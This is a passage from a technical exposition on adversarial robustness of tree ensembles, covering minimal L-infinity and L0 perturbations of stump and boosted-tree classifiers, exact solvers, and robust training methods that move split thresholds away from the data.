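Andriushchenko and Hein found that the exact minimal L-infinity perturbations of their stump ensembles were sparse. Minimal perturbations might be expected to cover the whole image, because once one pixel has changed, others can change by the same amount without increasing the perturbation's L-infinity size. Kantchelian and colleagues describe the norm's typical effect as changes of the smallest possible magnitude spread evenly over the features. This is roughly right for neural networks. Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* that L-infinity attacks have to modify every pixel and colour channel.

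The difference comes from the model. Suppose the margin were linear in the pixels, so that a perturbation $\delta$ changed it from $m$ to $m + \sum_k w_k \delta_k$. Ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, the smallest radius that brings the margin to zero is $m / \sum_k |w_k|$. At that radius, every pixel with a non-zero weight must move by the full radius in the direction that lowers the margin. If one of these pixels stayed fixed, the others would have to move further. A neural network is not linear, but its output usually responds to small changes in nearly every pixel, so its smallest adversarial perturbations also tend to change nearly every pixel.

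A tree ensemble's output can change only when a pixel crosses a threshold. Changing other pixels has no effect on the output, and it doesn't increase the perturbation's L-infinity size as long as no pixel changes by more than the current maximum. So there are usually many minimal perturbations of the same size, some that change a few pixels and some that change hundreds. Minimizing the L-infinity norm doesn't favor the sparse ones, so finding one requires a separate sparsity criterion.

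### Which pixels have to change

For a stump ensemble, we can sort the pixels by how much damage each can do within a radius $r$. With $S_k$ again the set of stumps on pixel $k$, define the pixel's drop as

$$D_k(r) = \sum_{s \in S_k} y f_s(x_k) \;-\; \min_{|\delta_k| \le r}\ \sum_{s \in S_k} y f_s(x_k + \delta_k).$$

The drop $D_k(r)$ is the most that changing pixel $k$ can lower the margin. It is never negative, because the pixel can keep its original value. The worst margin is the original margin minus the sum of the drops, $H(r) = yF(x) - \sum_k D_k(r)$. In the table, "helpful" means helpful to an attacker.

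| Kind of pixel | Thresholds on it | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | none | 0 |
| Out of reach | none that it can cross within the radius | 0 |
| Reachable but unhelpful | some within reach, but no reachable value lowers the margin | 0 |
| Helpful | some within reach, and a reachable value lowers the margin | above 0 |

Most of an image's pixels can be untested. Andriushchenko and Hein's robust ensemble for the digits 2 and 6 has 83 stumps, so it leaves at least 701 of the 784 pixels untested. Their ensemble for two speed-limit signs has 227 stumps and leaves at least 2,845 of the 3,072 features untested.

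The other three kinds depend on the input and the radius. In the four-pixel model, pixel 4 is out of reach at radius 0.02 and unhelpful from 0.05. Pixel 3 is out of reach until just above 0.20, where it becomes the most helpful pixel. A pixel's drop never shrinks as the radius grows, so a helpful pixel stays helpful.

A minimal perturbation needs to change only helpful pixels, and sometimes not all of them. Suppose the margin is 0.7 and three pixels have drops of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, available from distances of 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. Below 0.020, the available drops add up to at most 0.5, so the class stays the same. At 0.020 they add up to 1.0, and the class flips. The drops of 0.4 and 0.5 are enough to flip it, so the second pixel can keep its original value. The third pixel has to change, because otherwise the class would have flipped at a smaller radius.

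### How the printed stump routine handles ties

Andriushchenko and Hein's printed routine does not pick the sparse option. It starts each pixel at the left end of its interval, a change of $-r$, and replaces that change only if the running total falls strictly below its starting point. Otherwise it keeps the change, even when leaving the pixel alone would give the same margin.

The next table shows the results of applying the routine to different stumps on a pixel with value 0.50, a label of +1 and a radius of 0.20.

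| Threshold | $w_r$ | Effect of crossing it | Change returned | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none within reach | – | – | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.60 | +0.5 | raises the margin | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −0.5 | raises the margin | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.40 | +0.5 | lowers the margin | −0.20 | just over 0.10 downwards |
| 0.60 | −0.5 | lowers the margin | +0.10 | +0.10 |

In the third row, the routine finds an improvement over the left end, but the better cell is the one the pixel started in. The routine stores that cell's lower edge, so it moves the pixel to 0.40 even though the pixel didn't need to move. In the fourth row, the pixel does need to move down, but the routine moves it twice as far as necessary.

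As written, the listing also moves untested pixels by $-r$, because it loops over every pixel in the image. The accompanying text avoids this by saving changes only for features the ensemble uses, but that restriction doesn't prevent the unnecessary changes in the table.

None of this affects the L-infinity minimum or the worst margin, but it inflates the number of changed pixels and the L1 and L2 sizes, and it makes a picture of the perturbation misleading. To fix this, the routine should start each pixel with a change of zero and the total for its original cell, and accept another cell only if its total is lower. If several cells tie for the lowest total, the routine should choose the nearest one and move the pixel to the nearest point in that cell. A perturbation reaches the worst margin only if every pixel's total is at its minimum, so among perturbations that reach it, this rule gives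 the smallest change on each pixel and therefore the smallest size in all four norms.

The comparison needs a small tolerance. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding −0.1, −0.2 and +0.3 gives about $-6 \times 10^{-17}$ instead of 0, which would count as an improvement in a strict comparison.

We can't tell from the published pictures whether the released code has the same behaviour. Background pixels in MNIST have value 0, so an unnecessary decrease disappears when a program clips the image to its legal range. Only unnecessary changes to the strokes of the digit would be visible. One could test the code directly by taking a perturbation from `adv_examples.ipynb`, the notebook that draws these pictures according to the README of Andriushchenko and Hein's code, and restoring its changed pixels one at a time. If restoring a pixel leaves every stump's output the same, the change was unnecessary.

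### The fewest pixels for a stump ensemble

Even a perturbation without unnecessary moves may change more pixels than it needs to, because it aims for the worst margin and flipping the class only requires a margin of zero. For stumps, a ranking finds the fewest pixels at a given radius $r$:

1. Compute the drop $D_k(r)$ of every pixel that the ensemble tests.
2. Sort the drops from largest to smallest.
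3. Add them up in that order until the total reaches the margin. The number of drops added is the smallest possible number of changed pixels.

If the total never reaches the margin, no perturbation within the radius flips the class.

This works because each pixel affects the margin separately, so changing any $n$ pixels can lower it by exactly the sum of their drops. The $n$ pixels with the largest drops give the largest sum. If that sum is less than the margin, no set of $n$ pixels is enough.

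This is the L0 method of Wang and colleagues, except that each feature can move by at most $r$, instead of taking any value, when we compute its drop. Sorting the thresholds and the drops takes $O(T \log T)$ time in total, since $T$ stumps test at most $T$ pixels.

For the four-pixel model, whose margin is 1.1, the ranking gives:

| Radius | Drops available | Worst margin | Fewest pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
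| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.3 | none suffice |
| just above 0.02 | 0.8, 0.6 | −0.3 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.8, 0.6 | −0.3 | 2 |
| just above 0.20 | 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 | −1.5 | 1 |

The L-infinity and L0 minima found earlier are thus the two ends of a trade-off. Increasing the largest change from 0.02 to 0.20 reduces the number of changed pixels from two to one. Running the ranking at every threshold distance gives the whole trade-off for an input. The number of pixels never rises as the distance grows, because the drops never shrink.

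Croce and Hein show the same trade-off for a neural network. On one of their example photographs, an attack that could change pixels by any amount needed to change only 0.04% of them. When they limited how much each pixel could change, the attack changed 2.7%.

The smallest set of pixels is often not unique. Suppose the margin is 1.0 and the drops are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45. Two pixels are enough, but one of them must be the pixel with drop 0.6, because the other two drops add up to only 0.95. Either of the other pixels can complete the pair. In general, if $n$ is the fewest pixels, a pixel appears in every solution of that size exactly when the $n$ largest drops among the *other* pixels add up to less than the margin. This check is worth making before interpreting a particular pixel, because a program that returns one solution doesn't show whether others exist.

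With more than two classes, we run the ranking for each rival class and take the smallest count.

### Why ranking fails for deeper trees

Ranking relies on adding up the pixels' separate effects, which doesn't work for deeper trees. In this small ensemble, it picks the wrong pixels:

- Tree 1, a stump: +0.3 if pixel P is below 0.5, otherwise −0.3.
- Tree 2, of depth two: −0.5 if pixels Q and R are both at least 0.5, otherwise +0.7.

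All three pixels start at 0.4, the label is +1 and the radius is 0.1. The margin is 1.0. Changing P lowers it by 0.6, and changing Q or R alone does nothing, so P ranks first. The individual drops add up to 0.6, which is less than the margin, so the input wrongly appears safe. But raising Q and R together brings the margin to −0.2. The smallest solution therefore changes only Q and R, not the top-ranked pixel P.

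Recomputing the drops after each change helps only partly. Kantchelian and colleagues use this kind of greedy search as their fast approximate attack under L0. At each step it changes the single feature that moves the output furthest towards the other class, then repeats from the new input. In the example, it would change P first, after which no single change would lower the margin further.

Their algorithm, symbolic prediction, makes each step fast. It avoids running the whole model for every possible value of every feature, which would be slow for ensembles of a thousand trees. It walks down each tree once with an input that may differ from the current one in at most one feature, and abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would require changing a second. At each leaf it records which feature changed, the interval of values that leads there, and the resulting change in the tree's output.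 Adding these records across trees gives the best single-feature change for the whole ensemble, in time of order $N \log N$ for a model of size $N$. Single-pixel drops can therefore be computed exactly and quickly for deep trees too, but the mistake is to add the drops for different pixels together.

CornerSearch, Croce and Hein's attack on greyscale images, tries turning each pixel fully black and fully white, which takes 1,568 model runs for an MNIST image. It ranks these changes by their effect on the output. To avoid committing to an early choice, it then combines $k$ changes drawn at random from the top $N$ and raises $k$ until a combination flips the class. It draws the change ranked $i$ with probability $(2N - 2i + 1)/N^2$, so the top change is $2N - 1$ times as likely to be drawn as the last.

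The attack needs only the model's output, so it would also run on tree ensembles. However, it favours pixels that change the output on their own, and in the example it would rank Q and R last. Trying only black and white can also miss a pixel whose worst value is in between, as with the four-stump pixel earlier.

### Minimising the radius, then the number of pixels

For deep trees, the mixed-integer program can find the exact minimum number of pixels that must change. Kantchelian and colleagues minimise one norm at a time, but their program already has the parts needed to combine two norms by running the solver twice.

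The first run minimises the L-infinity size, as before. Call the result $r^*$.

The second run keeps the constraints for the trees and the class change, but requires every pixel to stay within $r^*$ and minimises the number of changed pixels. Suppose the original value of pixel $k$ lies in interval $j$ of that pixel's thresholds, with the intervals numbered from 0. The pixel is still in its original interval exactly when the test against the upper edge is true and the test against the lower edge is false. The number of changed pixels is therefore

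$$\sum_k \left(1 - p^{(k)}_{j+1} + p^{(k)}_{j}\right),$$

where $p^{(k)}_i$ is the variable for the test of pixel $k$ against its $i$-th threshold. Below the lowest threshold we set $p^{(k)}_0 = 0$, and above the highest we set $p^{(k)}_{K+1} = 1$, with $K$ the number of thresholds on that pixel. The objective is linear and needs no new variables.

The radius limit also makes the problem smaller, as in the yes-or-no version of the program, because it fixes the result of every test whose threshold is out of reach.

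Setting the limit halfway between $r^*$ and the next larger threshold distance is safer than setting it to exactly $r^*$, where rounding could exclude the threshold that determined $r^*$. No other cell comes within reach before that next distance, so the solver has the same choices as at $r^*$. Placing each pixel at the nearest point of its chosen interval then gives a perturbation of size $r^*$.

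In the toy ensemble at (0.3, 0.4), the first run gives a radius of 0.2, and the second run shows that both pixels must change at that radius. If the order is reversed, only one pixel, $x_1$, has to change, and the smallest possible change to it is 0.3.

Using one solver run to find the smallest radius and a second to find the fewest changed pixels at that radius avoids a precision problem. A single run could minimise the radius plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each changed pixel, but $\lambda$ must be small enough that the total penalty over all 784 pixels never justifies a larger radius. If two threshold distances differ by 0.0001, $\lambda$ has to be below about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$, which is smaller than a typical solver's tolerance.

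The second objective is a whole number, so the solver can stop before its bounds meet. If it has found a solution with seven pixels and proved a lower bound of 6.2, seven is the minimum. If the first run stopped before proving its radius minimal, the second run gives the fewest pixels at the best radius found, which may be fewer than the true minimal radius would require.

After finding a solution that changes seven pixels, we can search for a different set of seven by adding a constraint that at most six of the original seven change. If there is none, the original set is the only set of seven that works at that radius. To test whether a pixel is indispensable, we can hold it at its original value and check whether changing the other pixels within the radius can still flip the class.

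### What the published pictures show

The best direct evidence of sparsity comes from Andriushchenko and Hein's exact adversarial examples for stump ensembles that separate 1s from 5s and 2s from 6s. They explain the sparsity by saying that they change only pixels whose stumps help lower the margin, which is right provided the code leaves the other pixels unchanged. The evidence is qualitative because they show images without counting the changed pixels, although the count can't exceed the number of stumps.

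The pictures for deeper trees are weaker evidence. They come from a binary search with the cube attack, not an exact method, and Andriushchenko and Hein removed changes to features that don't affect any split before drawing them. Without that removal, the pictures would show many more changed pixels, because each step of the attack moves about half the pixels, whether or not the model tests them. A black pixel that moves down ends at 0, so an untested black pixel has a probability of a quarter of being different after one accepted step, rising towards a half after many. The attack itself does not produce sparse perturbations, so the sparsity in the final pictures comes partly from removing these changes. Removing them is legitimate because they have no effect on the output.

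Their filter also keeps more than necessary. With 88 trees of depth four, as in their robust model for 2s and 6s, there can be up to 1,320 splits, enough to test every pixel in the image. But each tree tests at most four pixels on the altered image's path to a leaf, so at most 352 pixels need to stay changed. Changes to the others can be undone without affecting any leaf. One can undo more changes by finding the ranges of pixel values that lead to the same leaves as the altered image, then moving the original image to the nearest point within those ranges. This undoes every change not needed to reach those leaves, and no pixel ends up further from its original value than before. Andriushchenko and Hein report that the perturbation affected more pixels in a few of the tree images than in the stump images, and suggest that this may be an artefact of the attack, which this procedure would test.

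### Maps of the pixels a model uses

Kantchelian and colleagues mapped how often their L0 solutions changed each pixel across 100 test images that all their models classified correctly. The solutions are exact for ordinary boosted trees and random forests. For the neural network and one other model, they come from a greedy search, so those maps reflect the search as well as the model. Even in the exact maps, if two pixels are interchangeable and the solver always returns the same one, that pixel looks important and the other irrelevant.

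Andriushchenko and Hein's maps count how many times the trees split on each pixel, without using perturbations. On both pairs of digits, their robust model split on pixels near the border more often than the ordinary one did. These maps are easy to compute, but they ignore the size of the leaf outputs, so a pixel with ten unimportant splits looks more important than one with a single decisive split.

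In the four-pixel model, three maps give different results, all correct, because they measure different things. Split counts rank all four pixels equally, an L0 map for this input marks only pixel 3, and a map of minimal L-infinity changes marks only pixels 1 and 2.

Such maps are most useful for exposing a model that relies on too few pixels. Andriushchenko and Hein's ordinary trees had a test error of 0.9% on photographs of either a 100 speed limit sign or a roadworks sign, but the map showed that the model used almost none of the image. They point out that shifting the photographs by several pixels would ruin the model's performance, which the test error does not reveal.

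Models that rely on a few features are also easier to fool. Kantchelian and colleagues compared two linear models with the same 1.5% test error. The one trained with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights was noticeably easier to evade, which they attribute to large weights on particular pixels.

### Why a small set of pixels is not a full explanation

Adversarial examples show which changes affect the model's decision, and Andriushchenko and Hein suggest using them to explain individual decisions. They don't claim that the altered images look like a gradual change from one digit to another, as those of robustly trained neural networks can, and they would not expect this from such simple classifiers.

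If an adversarial example is proven minimal and changes the fewest pixels possible at its radius, the pixels it changes show where the decision is easiest to overturn. These may be far from the pixels that most support the decision.

In the four-pixel model, the minimal L-infinity change does not alter pixel 3, which supports the class most, or pixel 4, which counts against it.

The L0 solution has the opposite problem, because it can make a pixel seem necessary when it isn't. At a radius just above 0.20, pixel 3 is the only pixel that can flip the class alone, but pixels 1 and 2 can flip it together with much smaller changes.

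Neither solution tells us which pixels are enough to *keep* the class. For that, we hold some pixels at their original values and let all the others take their worst values between 0 and 1:

| Pixels held fixed | Lowest possible margin | Class guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.1 | no |
| 3 | −0.3 | no |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 0.3 | yes |

Any set of pixels that guarantees the class when fixed must include pixel 3, because changing pixel 3 alone can change the class. Fixing the two pixels in the minimal L-infinity perturbation does not guarantee the class.

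## How robust training moves the thresholds

In ordinary boosting, moving a split's threshold between two neighbouring pixel values in the training data doesn't change the training loss, so training doesn't favour thresholds farther from the data.

On MNIST, this puts many thresholds where small changes can cross them. Andriushchenko and Hein point out that more than 80% of the pixel values are exactly 0 or 1. Most of the others come from the soft edges of strokes. Across thousands of images, a pixel near a stroke's edge takes many different grey levels, so neighbouring values in the data are often only a level or two apart. If a pixel is usually black in one class and usually has some ink in the other, the best split may separate 0 from everything above it, which puts the threshold between 0 and the smallest grey value in the data. Similarly, the threshold is near 1 when the best split separates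 full ink from anything less.

A change of one grey level can then cross many thresholds at once. Suppose 60 black pixels each have a threshold within one grey level, and crossing each threshold lowers the margin by 0.02. Raising all 60 pixels by one level lowers the margin by 1.2, which is enough to flip an image with a margin of 1.0. The L-infinity size of this change is only 0.004.

### One split, fitted both ways

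Robust training chooses each split and its leaf values to minimise the loss after the worst perturbation within the training radius $\varepsilon$. For example, suppose there are eight training images and one pixel. The pixel is 0 in all four images labelled −1. Of the four images labelled +1, one has the value 0.02 and three have the value 1. Fitting the first stump means choosing a threshold and two leaf values that minimise the exponential loss. If a leaf contains only one class, an infinite leaf value would minimise the loss, so Andriushchenko and Hein cap leaf values at about ±1, and the example does the same.

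With a training radius of 0.3, the two natural thresholds compare as follows:

| Threshold | Leaf values (below, above) | Loss on unchanged images | Loss after the worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, leaves fitted to unchanged images | −1, +1 | 2.94 | 14.70 |
| 0.01, leaves fitted to the worst case | 0, 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.50 | −0.69, +1 | 5.10 | 5.10 |

Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.01, which classifies all eight images correctly. But an attacker can raise the four black pixels above that threshold and lower the 0.02 pixel below it, causing five of the eight images to be misclassified. Changing the leaf values doesn't help, because the values that do best in the worst case are both 0, which is the same as having no split.

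With the threshold at 0.50, no image can cross it. Black pixels can rise to at most 0.30, the 0.02 pixel can rise to 0.32, and white pixels can fall no lower than 0.70. Robust training therefore leaves one error, on the image with value 0.02, but keeps seven images correctly classified even when perturbed.

Robust training can also make a tree split on a different feature. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give an example with ten points and two features in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. The best split without an attacker classifies eight points correctly, but all ten lie so close to its threshold that an attacker can cause every one to be misclassified. A split on the other feature classifies seven points correctly, both before and after the worst perturbation.

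### The exact robust loss for stumps

For an ensemble $F$ and training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, robust training solves

$$\min_F\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(y_i F(x_i+\delta)\big).$$

The loss $L$ falls as the margin rises, so the largest loss within the radius is the loss at the worst margin. The stump method from earlier computes that margin exactly, so Andriushchenko and Hein can use the method in training as well as testing.

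When the algorithm tries a new stump on pixel $j$, with threshold $b$ and output $w_l + w_r\,\mathbb{1}[x_j \ge b]$, the worst contributions of all the other pixels stay the same. Let $A_i$ be their sum for image $i$. The attacker can leave pixel $j$ on either side of $b$. Let $h_l$ be the lowest total that the existing stumps on this pixel can give below $b$, and $h_r$ the lowest they can give at or above it, both within the radius and multiplied by the label. The new worst margin is

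$$A_i + y_i w_l + \min\big(h_l,\ h_r + y_i w_r\big).$$

If the pixel can reach only one side, only that side's term applies. For a fixed threshold, the loss is convex in $w_l$ and $w_r$, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The algorithm improves the two values in turn. Under the exponential loss, a formula gives the best $w_l$ for any $w_r$, and bisection finds the best $w_r$.

The algorithm must still choose the threshold. A threshold puts image $i$ at risk only if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of that image's pixel value $x_{ij}$, so the algorithm tries thresholds just outside this range, at $x_{ij} - \varepsilon - \nu$ and $x_{ij} + \varepsilon + \nu$, where $\nu$ is a tiny offset. If a run of thresholds gives the same lowest loss, the algorithm takes the middle of the run. In the eight-image example, every threshold from just above 0.30 to 0.70 gives a loss of 5.10, so the algorithm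 chooses 0.50.

This update is not quite globally optimal once a pixel has several stumps, although Andriushchenko and Hein describe it that way. The worst loss can also change when $b$ passes an existing threshold on the same pixel, and their list of candidates omits those positions. Adding them would fix this.

### Deeper trees

Computing the exact worst margin repeatedly takes too long for deeper trees, so Andriushchenko and Hein train them on the tree-by-tree bound. They choose each new tree so that its own worst output reduces the loss at that bound the most. Lowering this loss also limits the true worst loss.

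The algorithm grows the new tree one split at a time, as ordinary boosting does, but an image whose pixel lies within $\varepsilon$ of a threshold goes down both branches. That image then affects later splits on both sides. A split that helps in one branch can hurt overall, because the image's worst leaf may be in the other branch. After growing the tree, the algorithm works back from the leaves and removes splits that don't lower the bound for the whole tree. The root split always lowers the bound, so every tree added to the ensemble does too, even if only that split remains.

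Scaling down each new tree's output, a common way to prevent overfitting, preserves this guarantee. The bound is convex in the leaf values, so if adding the full tree lowers it, adding the scaled-down tree also lowers it.

The bound also works for stumps. Training on it took, on average, about a quarter as long as training on the exact loss, and the resulting models were similarly robust.

### Scoring a split by its worst case

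Chen and colleagues, whose verification method was a separate paper, changed the split score inside XGBoost instead. For each image, XGBoost computes the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's output. If $G$ and $Q$ are the sums of these derivatives over the images at a node, and $L$ and $R$ mark the left and right branches, a split's score is

$$S = \frac12\left[\frac{G_L^2}{Q_L+\lambda} + \frac{G_R^2}{Q_R+\lambda} - \frac{G^2}{Q+\lambda}\right] - \gamma,$$

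where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ penalise complexity. A high score means that the split separates images that need different corrections.

The robust version uses the lowest score an attacker can cause. Only images within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold can change sides, but $m$ such images can be arranged in $2^m$ ways. Chen and colleagues try four: leave every image where it is, move all $m$ to the right, move all $m$ to the left, or switch each of the $m$ to the opposite side. They use the lowest of the four scores to approximate the true worst case.

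Here are the scores for the eight-image example at the first tree, with logistic loss, $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$. The candidate thresholds are midpoints between neighbouring pixel values, so the second threshold is 0.51.

| Threshold | No change | All right | All left | Swap | Robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

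Ordinary XGBoost chooses 0.01 and the robust version chooses 0.51, in agreement with the calculation above.

The shortcut can miss the worst case. Suppose two images labelled −1 are firmly on the left of the threshold and two labelled +1 are firmly on the right. Four more, two of each label, are on the left but close enough to cross. All four arrangements the shortcut checks score 0.53. But if only the two −1 images that can cross do so, each side has two images of each label and the score drops to 0.

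The score is also more lenient than Andriushchenko and Hein's robust loss, because XGBoost's formula assumes that the leaf values are optimized after the attacker has moved the images. An attack therefore lowers the score by mixing the classes. In a finished model, the leaf values are fixed before the attack, so moving an image to the wrong leaf does more damage. Andriushchenko and Hein's method fixes the leaf values first, which may partly explain why it gave more robust trees on all eight of their two-class datasets.

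### Training on attacked examples

A more general approach is to attack the model during training and add the altered images, with their correct labels, to the training data. It works with any attack and any training software. It is the standard defence for neural networks but has worked less well for boosted trees.

Boosting never revises a tree, so when Kantchelian and colleagues generated new adversarial examples against the current model at each round, the first trees were never trained on attacks against the later model. Chen and colleagues suggest that these early trees remain a weak point of the finished ensemble. A neural network doesn't have this problem because training keeps updating all its weights. The choice of attack also matters. Kantchelian and colleagues trained against L0 attacks, which made their model more robust under L0 but noticeably less robust than the plain model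 under L1, L2 and L-infinity.

Andriushchenko and Hein trained each new tree on equal numbers of clean images and images altered by ten steps of the L-infinity cube attack. This improved robustness on most datasets, but less than training on the bound did. An attack may miss the worst change, so minimising the loss on attacked images can leave the true worst loss high. Model selection on validation data also led to early stopping. For 2s and 6s, the selected model had 6 trees, compared with 88 for training on the bound.

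Another option is to attack a finished model once and retrain from scratch, so that every tree is trained on the altered examples. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) did this in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* for XGBoost models and random forests that detect phishing links and network intrusions. They used Square Attack, which makes random changes to the features and keeps those that raise the model's loss. They added altered examples equal in number to 25% of the original training set.

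The reported robustness is average accuracy over attack sizes from 0 to 0.3, measured in standard deviations of each feature. An attack size of 0.3 here is therefore not the same distance as 0.3 on MNIST's scale.

| Data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.372 | 0.755 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.769 | 0.720 |
| Network intrusion | XGBoost | about 0.30 | about 0.37 |
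| Network intrusion | Random forest | 0.184 | 0.340 |

XGBoost's large gain on phishing came with a drop of only 0.001 in accuracy on unaltered data. Rajhans and Khawarev say these features have two or three possible values each. Moving a threshold within the gap between two such values doesn't affect any unaltered example, which may be why accuracy fell so little. They suspect that the forest got worse on the same data because full-size attacks were too aggressive for a model that was already fairly robust.

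These scores may overstate the improvement because they come from attacks on 300 test examples, with the same attack used in training and testing. On network intrusion, the retrained XGBoost model also did better against two other attacks, by 0.045 and 0.081, which suggests that its improvement was not limited to Square Attack. An exact solver could measure how much the minimum adversarial distances changed.

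### Where the thresholds end up

If a pixel is 0 in some images and 1 in others, a perturbation of at most $\varepsilon$ cannot move either value across a threshold that is above $\varepsilon$ and no higher than $1-\varepsilon$. A training radius of $\varepsilon = 0.3$ leaves a safe range from 0.3 to 0.7, and a radius of 0.5 would leave none.

Andriushchenko and Hein plotted histograms of every threshold in their depth-four trees for 2s and 6s. Almost all thresholds are very close to 0 or 1 in the plain model, but between 0.3 and 0.7 in the robust model, which was trained with a radius of 0.3. In the main text, they group the trees trained on attacked examples with the plain model. In the appendix, however, they say that these trees' thresholds look more like the robust model's, although many remain around 0 and 1.

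The safe range depends on the radius and the data. For the traffic signs, where the training radius was only 0.031, the robust model's thresholds often lie between 0.031 and 0.969, which excludes very few values. Like the maps of split counts, the histograms also don't show leaf values. A small change can still push a pixel with a value of 0.45 across a threshold of 0.5.

The large-spread training described earlier also restricts thresholds, but it keeps them away from one another, not from the data. A threshold could still be one grey level from a pixel's value.

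### Why minima gather just above the training radius

Robust training gives no benefit for robustness beyond the training radius. With a radius of 0.3, a black pixel can't cross a threshold at either 0.31 or 0.69, so the image's loss is the same for both. The threshold's position then depends on the other images, and it can end up at the very edge of the safe range.

Suppose the pixel value of 0.02 in the eight-image example were 0.62 instead. That image has label +1, and an attacker can lower its pixel to 0.32. A threshold of 0.50 would leave that image open to attack, with a total worst-case loss of 5.10. Any threshold above 0.30 and up to 0.32 makes all eight images safe and lowers the loss to 2.94. The threshold goes in the middle of that range, at 0.31, so the four black pixels are now safe only up to 0.01 beyond the training radius.

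The four-pixel example shows the effect on a minimum. Keep the leaf values and the input $(0.00,\ 1.00,\ 0.50,\ 0.20)$, and move the thresholds to where robust training might put them:

| Pixel | Value | Old threshold | New threshold | Old distance | New distance | Effect of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.31 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.6 |
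| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.35 | +0.4 |

As before, pixels 2 and 3 have to move slightly further than the distance listed.

All four pixels start on the same side of their thresholds as before, so the margin is still 1.1. At radius 0.3, the new thresholds raise the worst margin from −1.5 to 1.1 and reduce the exponential loss from 4.48 to 0.33. At 0.31, pixel 1 can cross and the worst margin falls to 0.3. Just above 0.31, pixel 2 can cross too, and the worst margin becomes −0.3. The L-infinity minimum has risen from 0.02 to 0.31, and the same two pixels determine it.

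Pixel 3 can still flip the class alone, so the L0 minimum is still one pixel, though pixel 3 now has to move by just over 0.35 instead of 0.20. Moving thresholds doesn't change how much each pixel can lower the margin when it can take any value. Robust training that only moved thresholds would therefore leave the L0 minimum of a stump ensemble unchanged, as long as pixels could still cross them.

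With the new thresholds, the smallest adversarial change under both L1 and L2 is to pixel 3 alone, by just over 0.35. Changing pixels 1 and 2 instead now requires 0.31 each, which gives an L1 size of 0.62 and an L2 size of 0.44. With the old thresholds, changing those two pixels by 0.01 and 0.02 was the smallest change.

In a real ensemble, many black pixels may have thresholds just above 0.3, so an L-infinity perturbation slightly larger than 0.3 can cross them all at once. Andriushchenko and Hein found that the exact minima of their robust stump models were usually slightly larger than 0.3, as expected. The tiny minima of plain models fit the same pattern, since ordinary training is robust training with a radius of 0. Some images still have minima below the training radius because the algorithm minimises the total loss and may increase the loss on a few images to reduce it on the rest,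 as it did with the 0.02 pixel.

### The cost in accuracy and time

Moving a threshold away from the best ordinary position usually costs some accuracy. Andriushchenko and Hein's test errors on unaltered data, in percent, for trees of depth four are:

| Data | Plain | Attacked examples | Chen and colleagues' method | Andriushchenko and Hein's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 or 6 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
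| Digits 1 or 5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sandals or sneakers | 1.7 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Cod-rna | 3.4 | 10.9 | 10.2 | 6.9 |
| Diabetes | 22.7 | 26.6 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| Signs, 30 or 70 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 11.5 | 13.8 |

The digits lose little accuracy because most pixels are 0 or 1, which leaves a wide gap for a safe threshold. Cod-rna loses much more, even with a training radius of just 0.025, probably because its features take values on both sides of any useful threshold. In the last row, both robust methods beat the plain model. Chen and colleagues suggest that a robust score can act as regularisation, since it favours thresholds with few training examples nearby. They also found that some robust models needed deeper trees to keep their accuracy, such as depth six instead of four for 2s and 6s.

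In their 2025 comparison on six tabular datasets, Gerlach and colleagues also measured the accuracy and training time of these methods and of Groot forests. For each dataset, they fixed a test radius (the size of perturbation each model had to withstand) and tuned the training radius separately. Each cell below gives accuracy on unaltered data, accuracy after the worst change within the test radius, and training time in seconds.

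| Data (test radius) | Plain boosting | Chen and colleagues' method | Andriushchenko and Hein's method | Groot forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud (0.00015) | 0.76 / 0.03 / 2.2 | 0.74 / 0.41 / 3.1 | 0.78 / 0.78 / 2,823 | 0.77 / 0.76 / 2.5 |
| Malware (0.007) | 0.56 / 0.45 / 1.9 | 0.59 / 0.46 / 14 | 0.60 / 0.60 / 442 | 0.59 / 0.58 / 3.2 |
| Ionosphere (0.04) | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.2 | 0.91 / 0.80 / 0.3 | 0.92 / 0.90 / 36 | 0.94 / 0.92 / 0.5 |
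| Adult income (0.0033) | 0.81 / 0.81 / 0.4 | 0.85 / 0.85 / 0.4 | 0.85 / 0.85 / 287 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.6 |

The threshold problem also occurs outside images, in the fraud data. Changing each feature by at most 0.00015 of its range is enough to ruin the plain boosted model, yet two of the robust methods avoid almost all of the damage without losing accuracy. Many of the plain model's thresholds must therefore have been extremely close to the data without improving accuracy. On the income data, by contrast, the plain model was already safe at the chosen radius, so robust training had little to improve.

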